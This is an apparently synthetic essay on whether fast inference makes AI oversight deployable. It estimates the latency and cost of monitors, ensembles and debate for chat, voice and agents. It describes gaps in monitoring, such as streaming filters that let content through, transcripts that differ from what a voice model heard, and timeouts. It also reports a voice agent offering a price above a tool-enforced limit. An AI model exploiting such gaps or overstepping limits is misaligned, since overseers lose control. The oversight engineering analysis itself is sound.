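# Will cheap, fast inference make debate, ensembles and multi-monitor oversight deployable?

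## What the oversight schemes are and where inference time goes

AI oversight means checking what an AI system writes or does, before it takes effect or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage. AI systems now produce more text and take more actions than people can read, so other AI models do much of the checking. Every such check is an extra model call, in which a program sends text to a model and waits for its reply. Running a trained model this way is called inference. It takes time and money, and some oversight schemes need a lot of it.

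Suppose an agent (a language model that can use tools) is working on a company's servers and proposes a command that would delete a directory. The operator could hold the command until a monitor, a second model that inspects the agent's work and flags trouble, has checked it. The operator could also ask five monitors and combine their verdicts, or have two models argue for and against the command while a third decides. Each of these checks delays the command, and the agent may propose hundreds of commands in an afternoon. Faster inference shortens the delay, but how much depends on how many model calls a scheme makes, which calls have to wait for others, and what takes up the time within each call.

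### The schemes

A single monitor adds one call, which can start as soon as the agent has finished writing the command. How long the call takes depends partly on the output the operator requests. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of how reliable such monitors are, used two formats. In one, the monitor answers only yes or no, and in the other it must also quote the evidence whenever it finds misbehavior. The quotes are more useful to a human reviewer, and writing them slows down only the items that the monitor flags.

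A probe is a very small classifier that reads the watched model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds only a little arithmetic and no model call. Running a probe requires access to those activations, which a customer who rents the model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Staged monitoring puts a cheap monitor in front of a more expensive one. The cheap monitor checks every command and passes on only those that look suspicious. Most commands therefore need one cheap call, but a flagged command needs two calls, and the expensive one can't start until the cheap one has finished. The average delay can be very low even when flagged commands take longer than if the operator had sent them straight to the expensive monitor.

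An ensemble is several monitors or judges that assess the same item, with a rule for combining their verdicts. Microsoft says the content filter in its Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the completion through an ensemble of classification models. The members of an ensemble don't need each other's output, so five calls can start together, and the operator waits for the slowest one but pays for all five. Under a majority rule, the operator can stop waiting once three monitors agree. If a single flag is enough to block a command, harmless commands, which make up most of the total, have to wait for all five verdicts.

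Debate is the scheme in which calls most obviously have to run one after another. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game for training models. Two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and a judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In the case of the deleted directory, the two answers are "run it" and "don't". With two statements from each agent and a verdict, the debate takes five calls, and each call after the first must wait for the previous one.

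Some of those calls can run at the same time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have both sides speak simultaneously within a round, so neither sees the other's speech until the next round. Two rounds and a verdict still take five calls, but only three sequential steps. Unlike the original protocol, theirs has one model propose an answer and a critic read it and decide whether to agree before the speeches begin, which adds a step. They also run a version with no rebuttals, in which the judge sees only the answer and the critic's opening position. An agent's proposed command is already an answer, so this version adds just two calls, first to the critic and then to the judge.

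Whichever version the operator picks, it runs once per action. Irving and colleagues specified one debate per action for training systems that act in an environment, because each action depends on the result of the last. If an operator debates every command live, the inference needed likewise grows with the number of commands.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the judge questions the consultant over a fixed number of rounds and then answers. With two rounds, there is an argument, a question, a reply and a verdict, all in series. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, which makes consultancy a rather weak baseline for debate.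 In "open" consultancy the consultant picks its own side, which is closer to ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

For one proposed command, the counts come out as follows.

| Scheme | Extra model calls | Calls that must run one after another |
|---|---|---|
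| Probe | 0 | 0 |
| Single monitor | 1 | 1 |
| Staged monitors (two stages) | 1, or 2 if the cheap monitor flags the command | 1 or 2 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 1 |
| Critic, then judge | 2 | 2 |
| Consultancy, two rounds with a question | 4 | 4 |
| Debate, two statements each, simultaneous rounds | 5 | 3 |
| Debate, two statements each, taking turns | 5 | 5 |

### What happens inside a call

These counts treat all calls as equal, but the calls aren't equal. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and it reads them very differently from how it writes them.

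The model reads its input in a phase called prefill, processing many tokens in parallel and storing intermediate results (the key-value cache) for later use. It then writes its output in a phase called decode, normally one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model can't start the next token until it has produced the current one (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*). For each output token, the chip has to read all the model's weights again, along with the key-value cache.

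Decode is slow because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights take up 14 gigabytes. A chip whose memory delivers about 2,000 gigabytes a second needs around 7 milliseconds to read them once, so a single user can't get more than about 145 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The arithmetic units sit idle for most of each step, waiting for data. Specialized inference chips and speculative decoding (a faster drafter proposes several tokens and the main model verifies them in one pass) both aim to reduce the time spent reading weights per token.

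*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) gives a formula for the time each of the two phases takes. Prefill takes ax² + bx + c for x input tokens. The squared term comes from attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and matters mostly for long inputs. Decode takes y(d + eB + fBx) for y output tokens, where B is the number of requests sharing the machine. For each output token, d is the fixed time for reading the weights, eB covers scheduling, and fBx covers reading each request's own cache. Decode time is therefore proportional to the number of output tokens.

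A monitor that reads a 20,000-token transcript and answers "no" spends nearly all its computing time in prefill. A debater that reads the same transcript and writes a 400-token argument needs the same prefill and then 400 decode steps. Doubling decode speed would therefore make the debate much faster but barely change the monitor's running time.

That changes if the monitor reasons before it answers. Many current models write reasoning tokens, text for their own use, before the visible answer, and these take as long to produce as any other tokens. At 10 milliseconds per token, which *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) converts to 100 tokens a second for one user, a monitor that writes 500 reasoning tokens delays the command by five seconds before it starts its one-word verdict. Debaters can add the same hidden delay. Kenton and colleagues prompted theirs to think in a private section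 and showed the judge only the argument, but the judge still has to wait for the private section to be written.

### Waiting time, speed and throughput

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first output token. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) includes network transmission, authentication and queueing in this time as well as prefill, and notes that queueing may be the largest part under heavy load. A reasoning model's first token may be a reasoning token, which is no use to an operator waiting for a verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore has a separate measure called time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning.

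Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives during decode. Since 3 November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has included the initial wait in what it calls output speed, so its newer figures are lower than the speed of decode alone, especially when the output is short.

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users together. It can be high even when each user gets a slow stream, because the machine processes requests in batches. Once the chip has read the weights, it can use them to produce the next token for many requests at once, so a bigger batch means more tokens from the same machine and a lower cost for each. But every request in the batch then waits a bit longer per token. Operators who promise quick responses have to limit batch size and give up throughput, a loss that Lian and colleagues call the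 "human tax". They argue that this loss is unnecessary for agents, because no person watches an agent's tokens arrive.

I think that objection needs splitting when it comes to oversight.

An agent can do nothing while a check holds up its command, so the check must be fast even if no person is watching the tokens. Checks on yesterday's transcripts are less urgent, so they can run in the largest and cheapest batches the machine allows.

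With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of prefill for the beginning of a prompt, and later requests with the same beginning skip that part. This suits monitors, since an agent's transcript grows at the end and a monitor that checks every command would otherwise reread the whole transcript each time. The match has to be exact from the first token, so five monitors with different instructions can share a cached transcript only if it comes before their instructions. They also have to run on the same model, because one model can't use another's stored results.

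Ensembles also have a caching problem. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that a new cache entry only becomes available once the first response has started, so five monitors that start together on a new transcript will each process it in full. The operator can save money by sending one request first and holding the other four until its response begins, but this adds an extra time to first token to the latency of a scheme that was attractive because no monitor had to wait.

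### Blocking, streaming and delayed checks

Whether this time delays the output or action depends on when the check runs. A blocking check must finish before the output appears or the action runs, so its whole duration adds to the delay. A streaming check runs while the model is still producing output and can cut that output off. A delayed check runs after the output or action has taken effect, so it adds no delay.

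AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a choice between the first two for text. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each chunk of a response until the filter has scanned it, which amounts to a series of small blocking checks. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each chunk immediately while the filter runs in the background. If the filter flags something, the service blocks later chunks, but the user may already have read inappropriate content. For checks on a user's request, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and running the check in parallel when lower latency matters more than avoiding wasted work.

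Stopping a deletion halfway mostly doesn't limit the harm the way stopping a paragraph halfway does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) sorts checks on agents by whether they happen before, during or after execution. Its examples of what can go wrong include unauthorized payments and misconfigured deployments. A delayed check can help the operator notice and repair the damage from actions like these, but only a blocking check can prevent it.

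### Error rates and the three tests

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags or blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. The monitor flags 15 of the harmful ones and 49 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and its false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Most of its flags, 49 out of 64, are false alarms, and a person or another system has to deal with each one. If only 2 of the 1,000 commands were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms and catch one or two harmful commands.

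Definitions vary between sources, which can mislead readers. Gaikwad's "policy violation rate" is the share of all responses that break the rules, so in the example it is only about half a percent even though the monitor misses a quarter of the harmful commands. Elasky and colleagues use "false positive" for a judge that endorses a wrong answer, but the equivalent error for a monitor, approving a bad command, is a false negative.

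An oversight scheme has to pass three separate tests before it is worth deploying:

- It is fast enough if the calls that run one after another fit within the latency budget, the longest delay a use can bear before it stops working for the person or process that waits.
- It is cheap enough if the operator can afford all the calls, including those that run in parallel and add no delay.
- It is accurate enough if it catches sufficient harm, at a false positive rate the operator can live with, to justify running it in place of something simpler.

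A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Five monitors running in parallel may be as fast as one but cost five times as much. A debate may fit the time and budget but leave the judge no better than a single monitor at spotting the bad command. Faster inference directly reduces delay, but it helps with cost only if the price per token doesn't rise with speed. It can improve accuracy only by allowing additional calls that turn out to be useful.

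## Setting the latency budget for chat, voice and agents

An oversight scheme is fast enough if its blocking checks fit within the product's latency budget. That budget is the longest acceptable wait minus the time the product already takes without oversight. The acceptable wait depends on who or what is waiting. Some agents have plenty of time left for a blocking check, but a voice product can exceed the acceptable wait before any check is added.

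### Chat

Interface designers have worked with three response-time thresholds since the late 1960s. On his website UX Tigers, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen says a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, as if the user rather than the computer had caused it. Up to about one second, people notice the delay but keep their train of thought. Beyond about ten seconds, they want to do something else while they wait.

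In chat, the time to first token matters most, since the user can begin reading once text appears. People seem to tolerate longer waits from a chatbot than from a menu, so a target above one second may be reasonable. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) made participants wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first token while they worked on writing and advice tasks. The delay hardly changed how people used the system. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did, apparently because people interpreted a delay as deliberation. Long waits sometimes led to frustration or doubts about reliability, and participants in an experiment have less reason to give up than customers do. The study therefore doesn't justify aiming for 20 seconds, but it also gives little reason to think a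 half-second check would ruin a chat product.

Two seconds to the first token is a cautious budget. If the model needs one second, that leaves one second for a blocking check. A check on the user's request may not need that second if it runs in parallel with the model.

### Voice

Conversation between people is much faster. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages, and found short gaps between turns in all of them. Each language's average gap was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that this mean was 208 milliseconds for answers to yes-or-no questions, with averages ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish.

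The usual figure of "a fifth of a second" is therefore a rounded average that depends on the method used. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* lists averages for English from 236 to 480 milliseconds across studies, while a later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

People can't compose a reply in 200 milliseconds either. Finding a word and preparing to say it takes upwards of 600 milliseconds, and a whole sentence takes well over a second, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. Listeners keep the gap short by planning their answer while the other person is still talking. A voice system that waits for the caller to finish before it starts work can't do this, so 200 milliseconds is a poor budget for it.

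Callers accept longer delays than that from a machine. In the user study from *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants favored the agents that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. Participants also found slower agents less competent.

Designers tend to aim for about one second between the end of the caller's speech and the first sound of the reply. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) divides that second up:

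- 150 to 300 milliseconds for deciding that the caller has finished and for speech recognition
- about 500 milliseconds for the language model's first token
- 100 to 200 milliseconds for speech synthesis to produce its first audio

These add up to between 750 and 1,000 milliseconds. That leaves at most 250 milliseconds, which also has to cover network delay.

The delay grows if a monitor has to read the whole reply before any of it plays. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) gives 1,600 milliseconds for a pipeline that finishes each stage before starting the next: 400 for recognition, 800 for the model and 400 for synthesis. Passing each sentence to the synthesizer as soon as the model has written it reduces the wait to 900, because after recognition the caller waits only for the first sentence (300) and the first audio (200). Holding the reply until the model has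 finished would raise the wait to 1,400. That adds half a second before the monitor starts reading, though faster decoding can recover much of it.

Products on the market already take more than one second to respond. *TASTE2* (2026) timed the ChatGPT Voice app in March 2026 and found that it took 1,370 milliseconds on average, and 2,240 after a one-minute question. OpenAI has since replaced the app's voice model with GPT-Live, in July.

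*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) measured how long a caller would wait to hear a reply from three systems that negotiate freight rates. Two were cascades, which chain separate models for speech recognition, language and speech generation, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third was GPT-Live. A program played the same recorded lines to all three and timed the replies. The median waits were 2.6 seconds for Pipecat, 3.1 for LiveKit and 2.4 for GPT-Live. These figures exclude the delay a telephone network would add. Replies that involved a tool call took about a second longer than those that didn't.

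An operator who relies on a system's own latency figures would overestimate the remaining latency budget. LiveKit's figure was 673 milliseconds shorter than the caller's actual wait, a gap longer than many blocking checks take. According to GPT-Live's own timestamps, the model began answering after 0.8 seconds, close to the figure OpenAI publishes. Most of the rest of the wait came from the audio passing through the network and OpenAI's service.

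Faster inference can shorten only part of a caller's wait. In Pipecat, the median reply without a tool call took 1.8 seconds, including about 0.7 seconds for the language model to produce its first chunk of text. With an instant model, the caller would still have waited more than a second.

### Agents

Time to first token hardly matters for an agent, because a tool can't run until the agent has written the full call. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on an inference chip, gives a customer-service example. A small model on a graphics processor serving one conversation takes about 2 milliseconds per token, so a turn of 1,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, takes two to three seconds. Fifteen turns take about half a minute, not counting the time for the tools or the customer's replies.

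Tools can take less time than the model or much more. In *SPORK* (2026), tool calls took 16% of total time on simulated company databases and 37% on a web-browsing benchmark. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found a share of 54% to 73% for agents that ran code under a time limit. For the coding agents in *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40% to 45% of the task time, starting the software environment took 31% to 48%, and tools took the rest, much of it to run tests.

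For an agent, a sensible budget is a share of the time each step already takes. If a step needs *m* seconds of model time and *t* seconds of tool time, and the operator will accept a slowdown of *p*, the check can take up to *p*(*m* + *t*) seconds. One model in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* took ten seconds a step (six steps a minute) and spent 4.3 of them generating text. With an accepted slowdown of 10%, an arbitrary but reasonable starting point, the check can take one second. The same rule allows only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for the customer-service agent, ignoring tool time. A one-second check on each of its fifteen turns would add 15 seconds to the customer's half-minute wait.

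Faster inference shortens the check, but it also shrinks this budget. If text generation in the ten-second step became ten times faster, the step would take about six seconds, and the 10% allowance would drop from 1 second to 0.6. A monitor still running on the old hardware would then use a larger share of the allowance.

The 10% rule applies only when somebody is waiting. A coding agent that works overnight could take twice as long without anyone noticing, so its operator should worry about cost instead. A delayed check has to finish while the action can still be reversed, whether or not anyone is waiting.

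The latency budget for reviewing finished work grows with the length of the task. *Taming Scylla* (2026) used three judges to assess a trivial job that the agent completed in 25 to 41 seconds. The judging took 128 to 178 seconds, or about four fifths of the total time. After an hour's work, three minutes of review would add only 5%.

### The slowest one percent

Average latency doesn't show the long waits that make people hang up, or how common delays become when a result depends on many calls. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) showed that rare slowdowns then affect a large share of requests.

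Suppose one check in a hundred is slow, independently of the others. A phone call with 20 checked replies then has an 18% chance of at least one slow check, and an agent run with 36 checked actions has a 30% chance. If an ensemble of five checks each of those actions and every member must answer, the run depends on 180 calls and the chance rises to 84%. To keep the whole ensemble within its time limit 99% of the time, each member must stay within it about 99.8% of the time. Real slowdowns tend to cluster when a server is overloaded, so fewer runs would be affected than these figures suggest, but each affected run would have several slow checks.

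The harm from a slow check depends on the use. Five seconds of silence on the phone sounds like a dead line, but an agent's owner may never notice the same delay, because tools' response times often vary far more than monitors' do. On the web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK*, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Voice products have some slow replies even without a monitor. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that one reply in twenty took longer than 4.5 seconds in all three systems, more than the four seconds they cite as the point where delays spoil the experience. In 31% of replies, LiveKit's detector waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds because it classified the caller's turn as unfinished, and faster chips won't shorten that wait.

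Slow checks also lead to wrongful blocks. For actions that need approval, OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* recommends keeping the action blocked if its check fails or times out. This is the safe choice, but if 1% of checks time out, about 1% of harmless actions get blocked only because the check was slow. For a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.5%, timeouts would then cause about two thirds of all wrongful blocks. The operator should therefore compare the latency budget with the time within which 99% of checks finish, and use the average to estimate cost.

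### Slack in streamed output

All of this concerns the wait before a reply starts. Once it has started, a check may have much more time to run, because people listen and read far more slowly than models write.

Speech at 150 words a minute uses about 3.3 tokens a second, so a 60-token reply takes about 18 seconds to speak. A model that generates 300 tokens a second finishes writing that reply in 0.2 seconds.

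If the reply is split into four sentences of 15 tokens, each takes about 4.5 seconds to speak. While the first sentence plays, the model needs 0.05 seconds to write the second, and the synthesizer needs perhaps 0.2 seconds to begin speaking it. That leaves about 4.3 seconds to check the second sentence before the caller would notice a gap. There are almost 9 seconds to check the third sentence and about 13 to check the fourth.

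This slack comes from the slowness of speech, and fast chips add very little to it. At 100 tokens a second, the second sentence would still have 4.2 seconds of slack. Faster inference lets a monitor do more reasoning in that time. A monitor that reasons for five seconds at 100 tokens a second would be too late for the second sentence, but at 300 tokens a second it would need only 1.7 seconds and finish comfortably.

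Checking the first sentence delays the reply, since no audio is playing while the check runs. Popoca Moran and colleagues suggest a brief filler such as "one second" whenever the agent calls a tool, and a filler could also cover the delay from a check. A fixed phrase of five words lasts two seconds, and the operator can approve it in advance. Callers would presumably tire of hearing it before every reply.

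If a person reads text on a screen at 240 words a minute, or about 5.3 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes 75 seconds to read. A model generating 300 tokens a second writes it in 1.3 seconds. A monitor can use the difference only if the application holds text back, because otherwise the reader can skip to the end or copy a block of code without reading it as soon as the model has written it. If the application releases 50 tokens at a time, an ordinary reader spends about nine seconds on each chunk, during which a monitor can check the next one. When a program consumes the output, there is no reading time in which to run the monitor.

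The simpler option is to hold the complete answer until the check has finished. This is the default for the guardrails (automatic checks on a model's input and output) described in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. Fast decoding clearly helps here. A 400-token answer takes four seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second, well over the two-second budget. At 300 tokens a second it takes 1.3 seconds, so a quick monitor could fit if the model also starts quickly.

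### Why speech-to-speech models have less slack

A monitor can check later sentences before they play only if their text exists before the audio. In a cascade it always does, because the synthesizer generates the audio from that text. Newer voice models go directly from speech to speech, and some listen while they talk.

Earlier speech-to-speech models took turns with the caller and kept much of the slack. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes output guardrails that run every 100 characters of transcript by default, and again on the full text. A hundred characters is about 17 words, or seven seconds of speech. Since the model usually produces its transcript faster than the audio plays, the guardrail can often cut off unsafe output before the caller hears it.

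GPT-Live, in contrast, decides many times a second whether to speak, pause or keep listening, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). Its next words depend on what it is hearing, so it presumably can't prepare much speech in advance. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the start of a reply reached the caller's ear a median of 171 milliseconds after it arrived at the computer handling the call. A monitor at that end of the line would have little more than 171 milliseconds to check the speech before delaying it.

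The monitor also has to work from a transcript, which can be late or wrong. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, GPT-Live's transcript fragments arrive unevenly, with approximate timings and no marker for the end of a turn. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' tests, the text of the caller's last word came back more than a second after the caller had stopped speaking. In OpenAI's older Realtime API, a separate model transcribes the caller, and OpenAI warns that the transcript can differ from what the voice model understood. A monitor that reads it may therefore approve a request that the voice model heard differently. The system's speech can also differ from its text, and Google Cloud's *Guardrails* includes a supervisor that flags such mismatches in either blocking or non-blocking mode.

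This is partly a deliberate design choice. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI put GPT-Live's audio on a dedicated fast path so that slow tools and other services can't interrupt it. Parts of the safety infrastructure still need separate user and assistant messages, which a server has to infer from partial transcripts and timing. The server may split or misattribute speech if it finalizes a message too early, but waiting delays everything that depends on the transcript.

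The usual approach for voice is to let the model speak and interrupt it when necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Developers who build on GPT-Live can run a small, fast model on the transcript and send an instruction to stop speaking. But the instruction can't retract what the caller has already heard, and it may not silence the model immediately. LiveKit notes that its framework can stop playing GPT-Live's audio, but that the model keeps generating speech until it stops on its own.

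The voice company ElevenLabs reports in *Guardrails* that a blocking check typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. In streaming mode, a caller may hear part of the offending reply, often less than 500 milliseconds (about one word), before the system ends the call. The company recommends streaming for voice and blocking for text. This fits the budgets above, which leave about 250 milliseconds for a check under a one-second voice target and about a second in chat.

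One word is tolerable in most conversations. Where it isn't, the operator can buffer GPT-Live's speech and release each segment after it has been checked. OpenAI documents this option and its drawbacks. Buffering adds latency, and discarded speech stays in the model's context, so the model may continue as if the caller had heard it. If the model produces speech no faster than people talk, buffering a 4.5-second sentence delays it by at least 4.5 seconds, and faster monitors can't reduce that minimum.

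OpenAI advises most applications to let the conversation run and block only actions, such as a refund or a booking, until their checks have passed. Actions leave time for checks, but speech can have consequences too. The freight agents had to submit each price to a tool that rejected anything above 21,000 pesos. In 65% of replies that needed a result from the price or compensation tools, GPT-Live started talking before the result arrived. In one call, it offered 24,000 pesos after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried, because the tool had no way to block what the model said.

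### The budgets

The budgets below keep the earlier assumptions of 15-token sentences, text released 50 tokens at a time, and a 10% slowdown for agents when someone is waiting. An operator who uses all of that 10% to check individual actions has none left for checking the finished task. The check should finish within each limit 99% of the time.

| Output or action | What sets the limit | Time available for a blocking check |
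|---|---|---|
| First spoken words | About 1 second from the end of the caller's speech | At most 0.25 seconds, including network time |
| Later speech | The length of the speech already playing | About 4 seconds for the second sentence and more for later ones if text precedes audio; almost none if the model listens while speaking |
| First chat token | About 2 seconds, and 10 at the very most | About 1 second if the model itself needs 1 |
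| Later chat text | The time it takes to read the text already shown | About 9 seconds per chunk if the application holds text back; otherwise none |
| Agent action | 10% of the time per step | About 1 second for a ten-second step; 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for a turn of two to three seconds |
| Finished agent task | 10% of the task, or the moment someone needs the result | 36 seconds after six minutes' work, 6 minutes after an hour's; hours if nobody needs the result until morning |

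## Estimating the time and cost an oversight scheme adds

Checking whether a scheme fits one of these budgets is mostly arithmetic. The operator needs to know which calls must wait for others, how many tokens each call reads and writes, and how fast the model does both.

### The two formulas

A single call takes

*t* = *h* + *x*/*p* + *y*/*s*

seconds. Here *h* is the fixed overhead (the network, authentication and any queue), *x* is the number of input tokens the model has to process, *p* is the prefill speed, *y* is the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens, and *s* is the output speed. Tokens that the model can fetch from a cache don't count towards *x*.

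To estimate the delay of a whole scheme, one can sort its calls into steps, where the calls within a step can run at the same time and each step waits for the one before. A step takes as long as its slowest call, and the total delay is the sum of the step times.

Cost is the sum over all calls, whatever their order. Each call costs

*c* = *ux* + *vz* + *wy*

where *z* is the number of cached input tokens and *u*, *v* and *w* are the prices per token for fresh input, cached input and output.

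Output speeds from Artificial Analysis already include the initial wait, so adding *h* to one of them counts the wait twice.

### A worked example

Suppose the overhead is 0.3 seconds per call and prefill takes no time. Ignoring prefill time is fine for short inputs. *PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) found that 2,048 extra input tokens added only 67 milliseconds to a small model's time to first token.

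The example uses four output speeds. The lowest, 50 tokens a second, is a little below the median of 61 that *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) estimated for OpenAI's coding agent Codex from logs of real use. The highest, 3,400, is within reach of specialized chips. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports bursts of up to 4,000 from a coding model that OpenAI runs on such chips.

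A monitor writes a reasoned verdict of 200 tokens. A debate has three rounds, with six speeches of 300 tokens each and a judgment of 500 tokens, for a total of 2,300 output tokens. At 300 tokens a second, generating them takes 7.7 seconds. Overhead of 0.3 seconds for each of the seven model calls adds 2.1 seconds, so the debate takes 9.8 seconds in all.

| Scheme | 50 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 3,400 tokens/s | Cost of 1,000 checks |
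|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 4.3 s | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | $9 |
| Five monitors in parallel | 4.3 s | 1.0 s | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | $45 |
| Debate, taking turns | 48 s | 9.8 s | 5.2 s | 2.8 s | $95 |
| Debate, simultaneous speeches | 29 s | 5.9 s | 3.1 s | 1.6 s | $93 |
| Debate, taking turns, 2,000 reasoning tokens per call | 328 s | 56 s | 24 s | 6.9 s | $305 |
| Debate, simultaneous speeches, 2,000 reasoning tokens per call | 189 s | 33 s | 14 s | 4.0 s | $303 |

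In these cost estimates, every call reads a 2,000-token item without caching, and the debaters and judge also read all earlier speeches. The prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every column uses the same prices, although a provider may charge more for speed.

One monitor at 300 tokens a second barely meets the one-second limit for the first token in chat. It can't meet the quarter-second limit for a voice reply at any output speed, because the overhead alone takes longer than that. The turn-taking debate can't meet the one-second limit at any speed either, because even if generating tokens took no time, its seven steps would each need an overhead below 0.14 seconds.

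Simultaneous speeches cut the debate from seven steps to four. This saves about 19 seconds at the lowest speed and a little over one second at the highest, or roughly 40% of the wait in both cases. It saves almost no money, since the debaters write just as much.

### Reasoning can use up the whole gain

With 2,000 reasoning tokens per call, the turn-taking debate generates 16,300 tokens, about seven times as many as the plain debate. An operator who moves from 50 to 300 tokens a second and lets the models reason waits 56 seconds, longer than the plain debate took on the old hardware. At 750 tokens a second, 15 times the original speed, the debate with reasoning takes half as long as the plain debate did at 50.

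Decode time is *y*/*s*, so multiplying the output by some factor cancels a speed increase of the same factor. For the single monitor, lengthening the verdict from 200 to 3,000 tokens cancels a 15-fold speed increase. This might be worthwhile if the extra reasoning catches more harm, but the operator would then be using the faster chips to improve accuracy, without shortening the wait.

Capping a monitor's output limits latency, but the cap has to leave room for an answer after the reasoning. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a small reasoning model school-level math problems with a limit of 256 output tokens. On average, the model spent all 256 on reasoning, and it scored 8.4%. A monitor with a similar cap would mostly return no verdict, and a system that blocks whenever a check fails would then block nearly everything.

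### Where faster decoding stops helping

Faster decoding shrinks only the last term of the time formula, so the other terms limit the overall speedup. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, formulated in 1967 for programs split across several processors. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) applies it to language-model inference.

Let *f* be the share of the original delay that goes to decoding. If decoding becomes *k* times faster, the rest of the delay stays at 1 − *f* and the decoding part shrinks to *f*/*k*. The whole scheme is then faster by a factor of

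*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

However large *k* gets, *S* can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

At 50 tokens a second, the single monitor spends 4.0 of its 4.3 seconds decoding, so *f* is 93% and the limit on its speedup is about 14. Going to 3,400 tokens a second makes decoding 68 times faster and the whole check 12 times faster. The plain debate gets 17 times faster (limit 23) and the debate with reasoning 48 times faster (limit 156). Fast chips help most with the schemes that generate the most text, though those schemes are still the slowest in the table.

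An operator can quickly tell whether more speed is worth paying for by comparing *s* with *y*/*h*, the speed at which decoding takes as long as the overhead. For the 200-token monitor, that speed is 667 tokens a second. Doubling the speed from there would shorten the wait by a quarter, and any increase would shorten it by half at most. The corresponding speed is about 1,100 tokens a second for the plain debate and 7,800 for the debate with reasoning.

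OpenAI ran into this limit in production. Its earlier flagship models ran at about 65 tokens a second, and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark runs at nearly 1,000. In the TraceLab logs, the median coding-agent step writes 214 tokens, which take 3.3 seconds at the old speed and 0.2 seconds at the new one. At the new speed, previously unnoticed delays made up most of the wait. Yu and Nathan report that users had to wait for the ordinary processors running OpenAI's service before they could use the chips running the model.

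The engineers replaced separate requests with a persistent connection and kept the conversation state in memory. They also changed some safety classifiers to read only new input instead of rereading the full history each time. Agent loops became up to 40% faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports an 80% reduction in overhead per round trip.

If all of the 0.3 seconds in the worked example shrank by 80%, the plain debate would take 1.1 seconds instead of 2.8 at 3,400 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, it would still take 46 seconds. The saving is 1.7 seconds at both speeds, but only the operator with fast chips would notice it.

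An overhead of 0.3 seconds may also be too low. Zhu and colleagues estimated a time to first token of 3.1 seconds per step for Codex, with transcripts that were usually longer than 100,000 tokens. Seven such waits add up to almost 22 seconds, so the plain debate would take 68 seconds at the lowest decoding speed and 22 at the highest. Decoding 68 times faster would make the debate only about three times faster.

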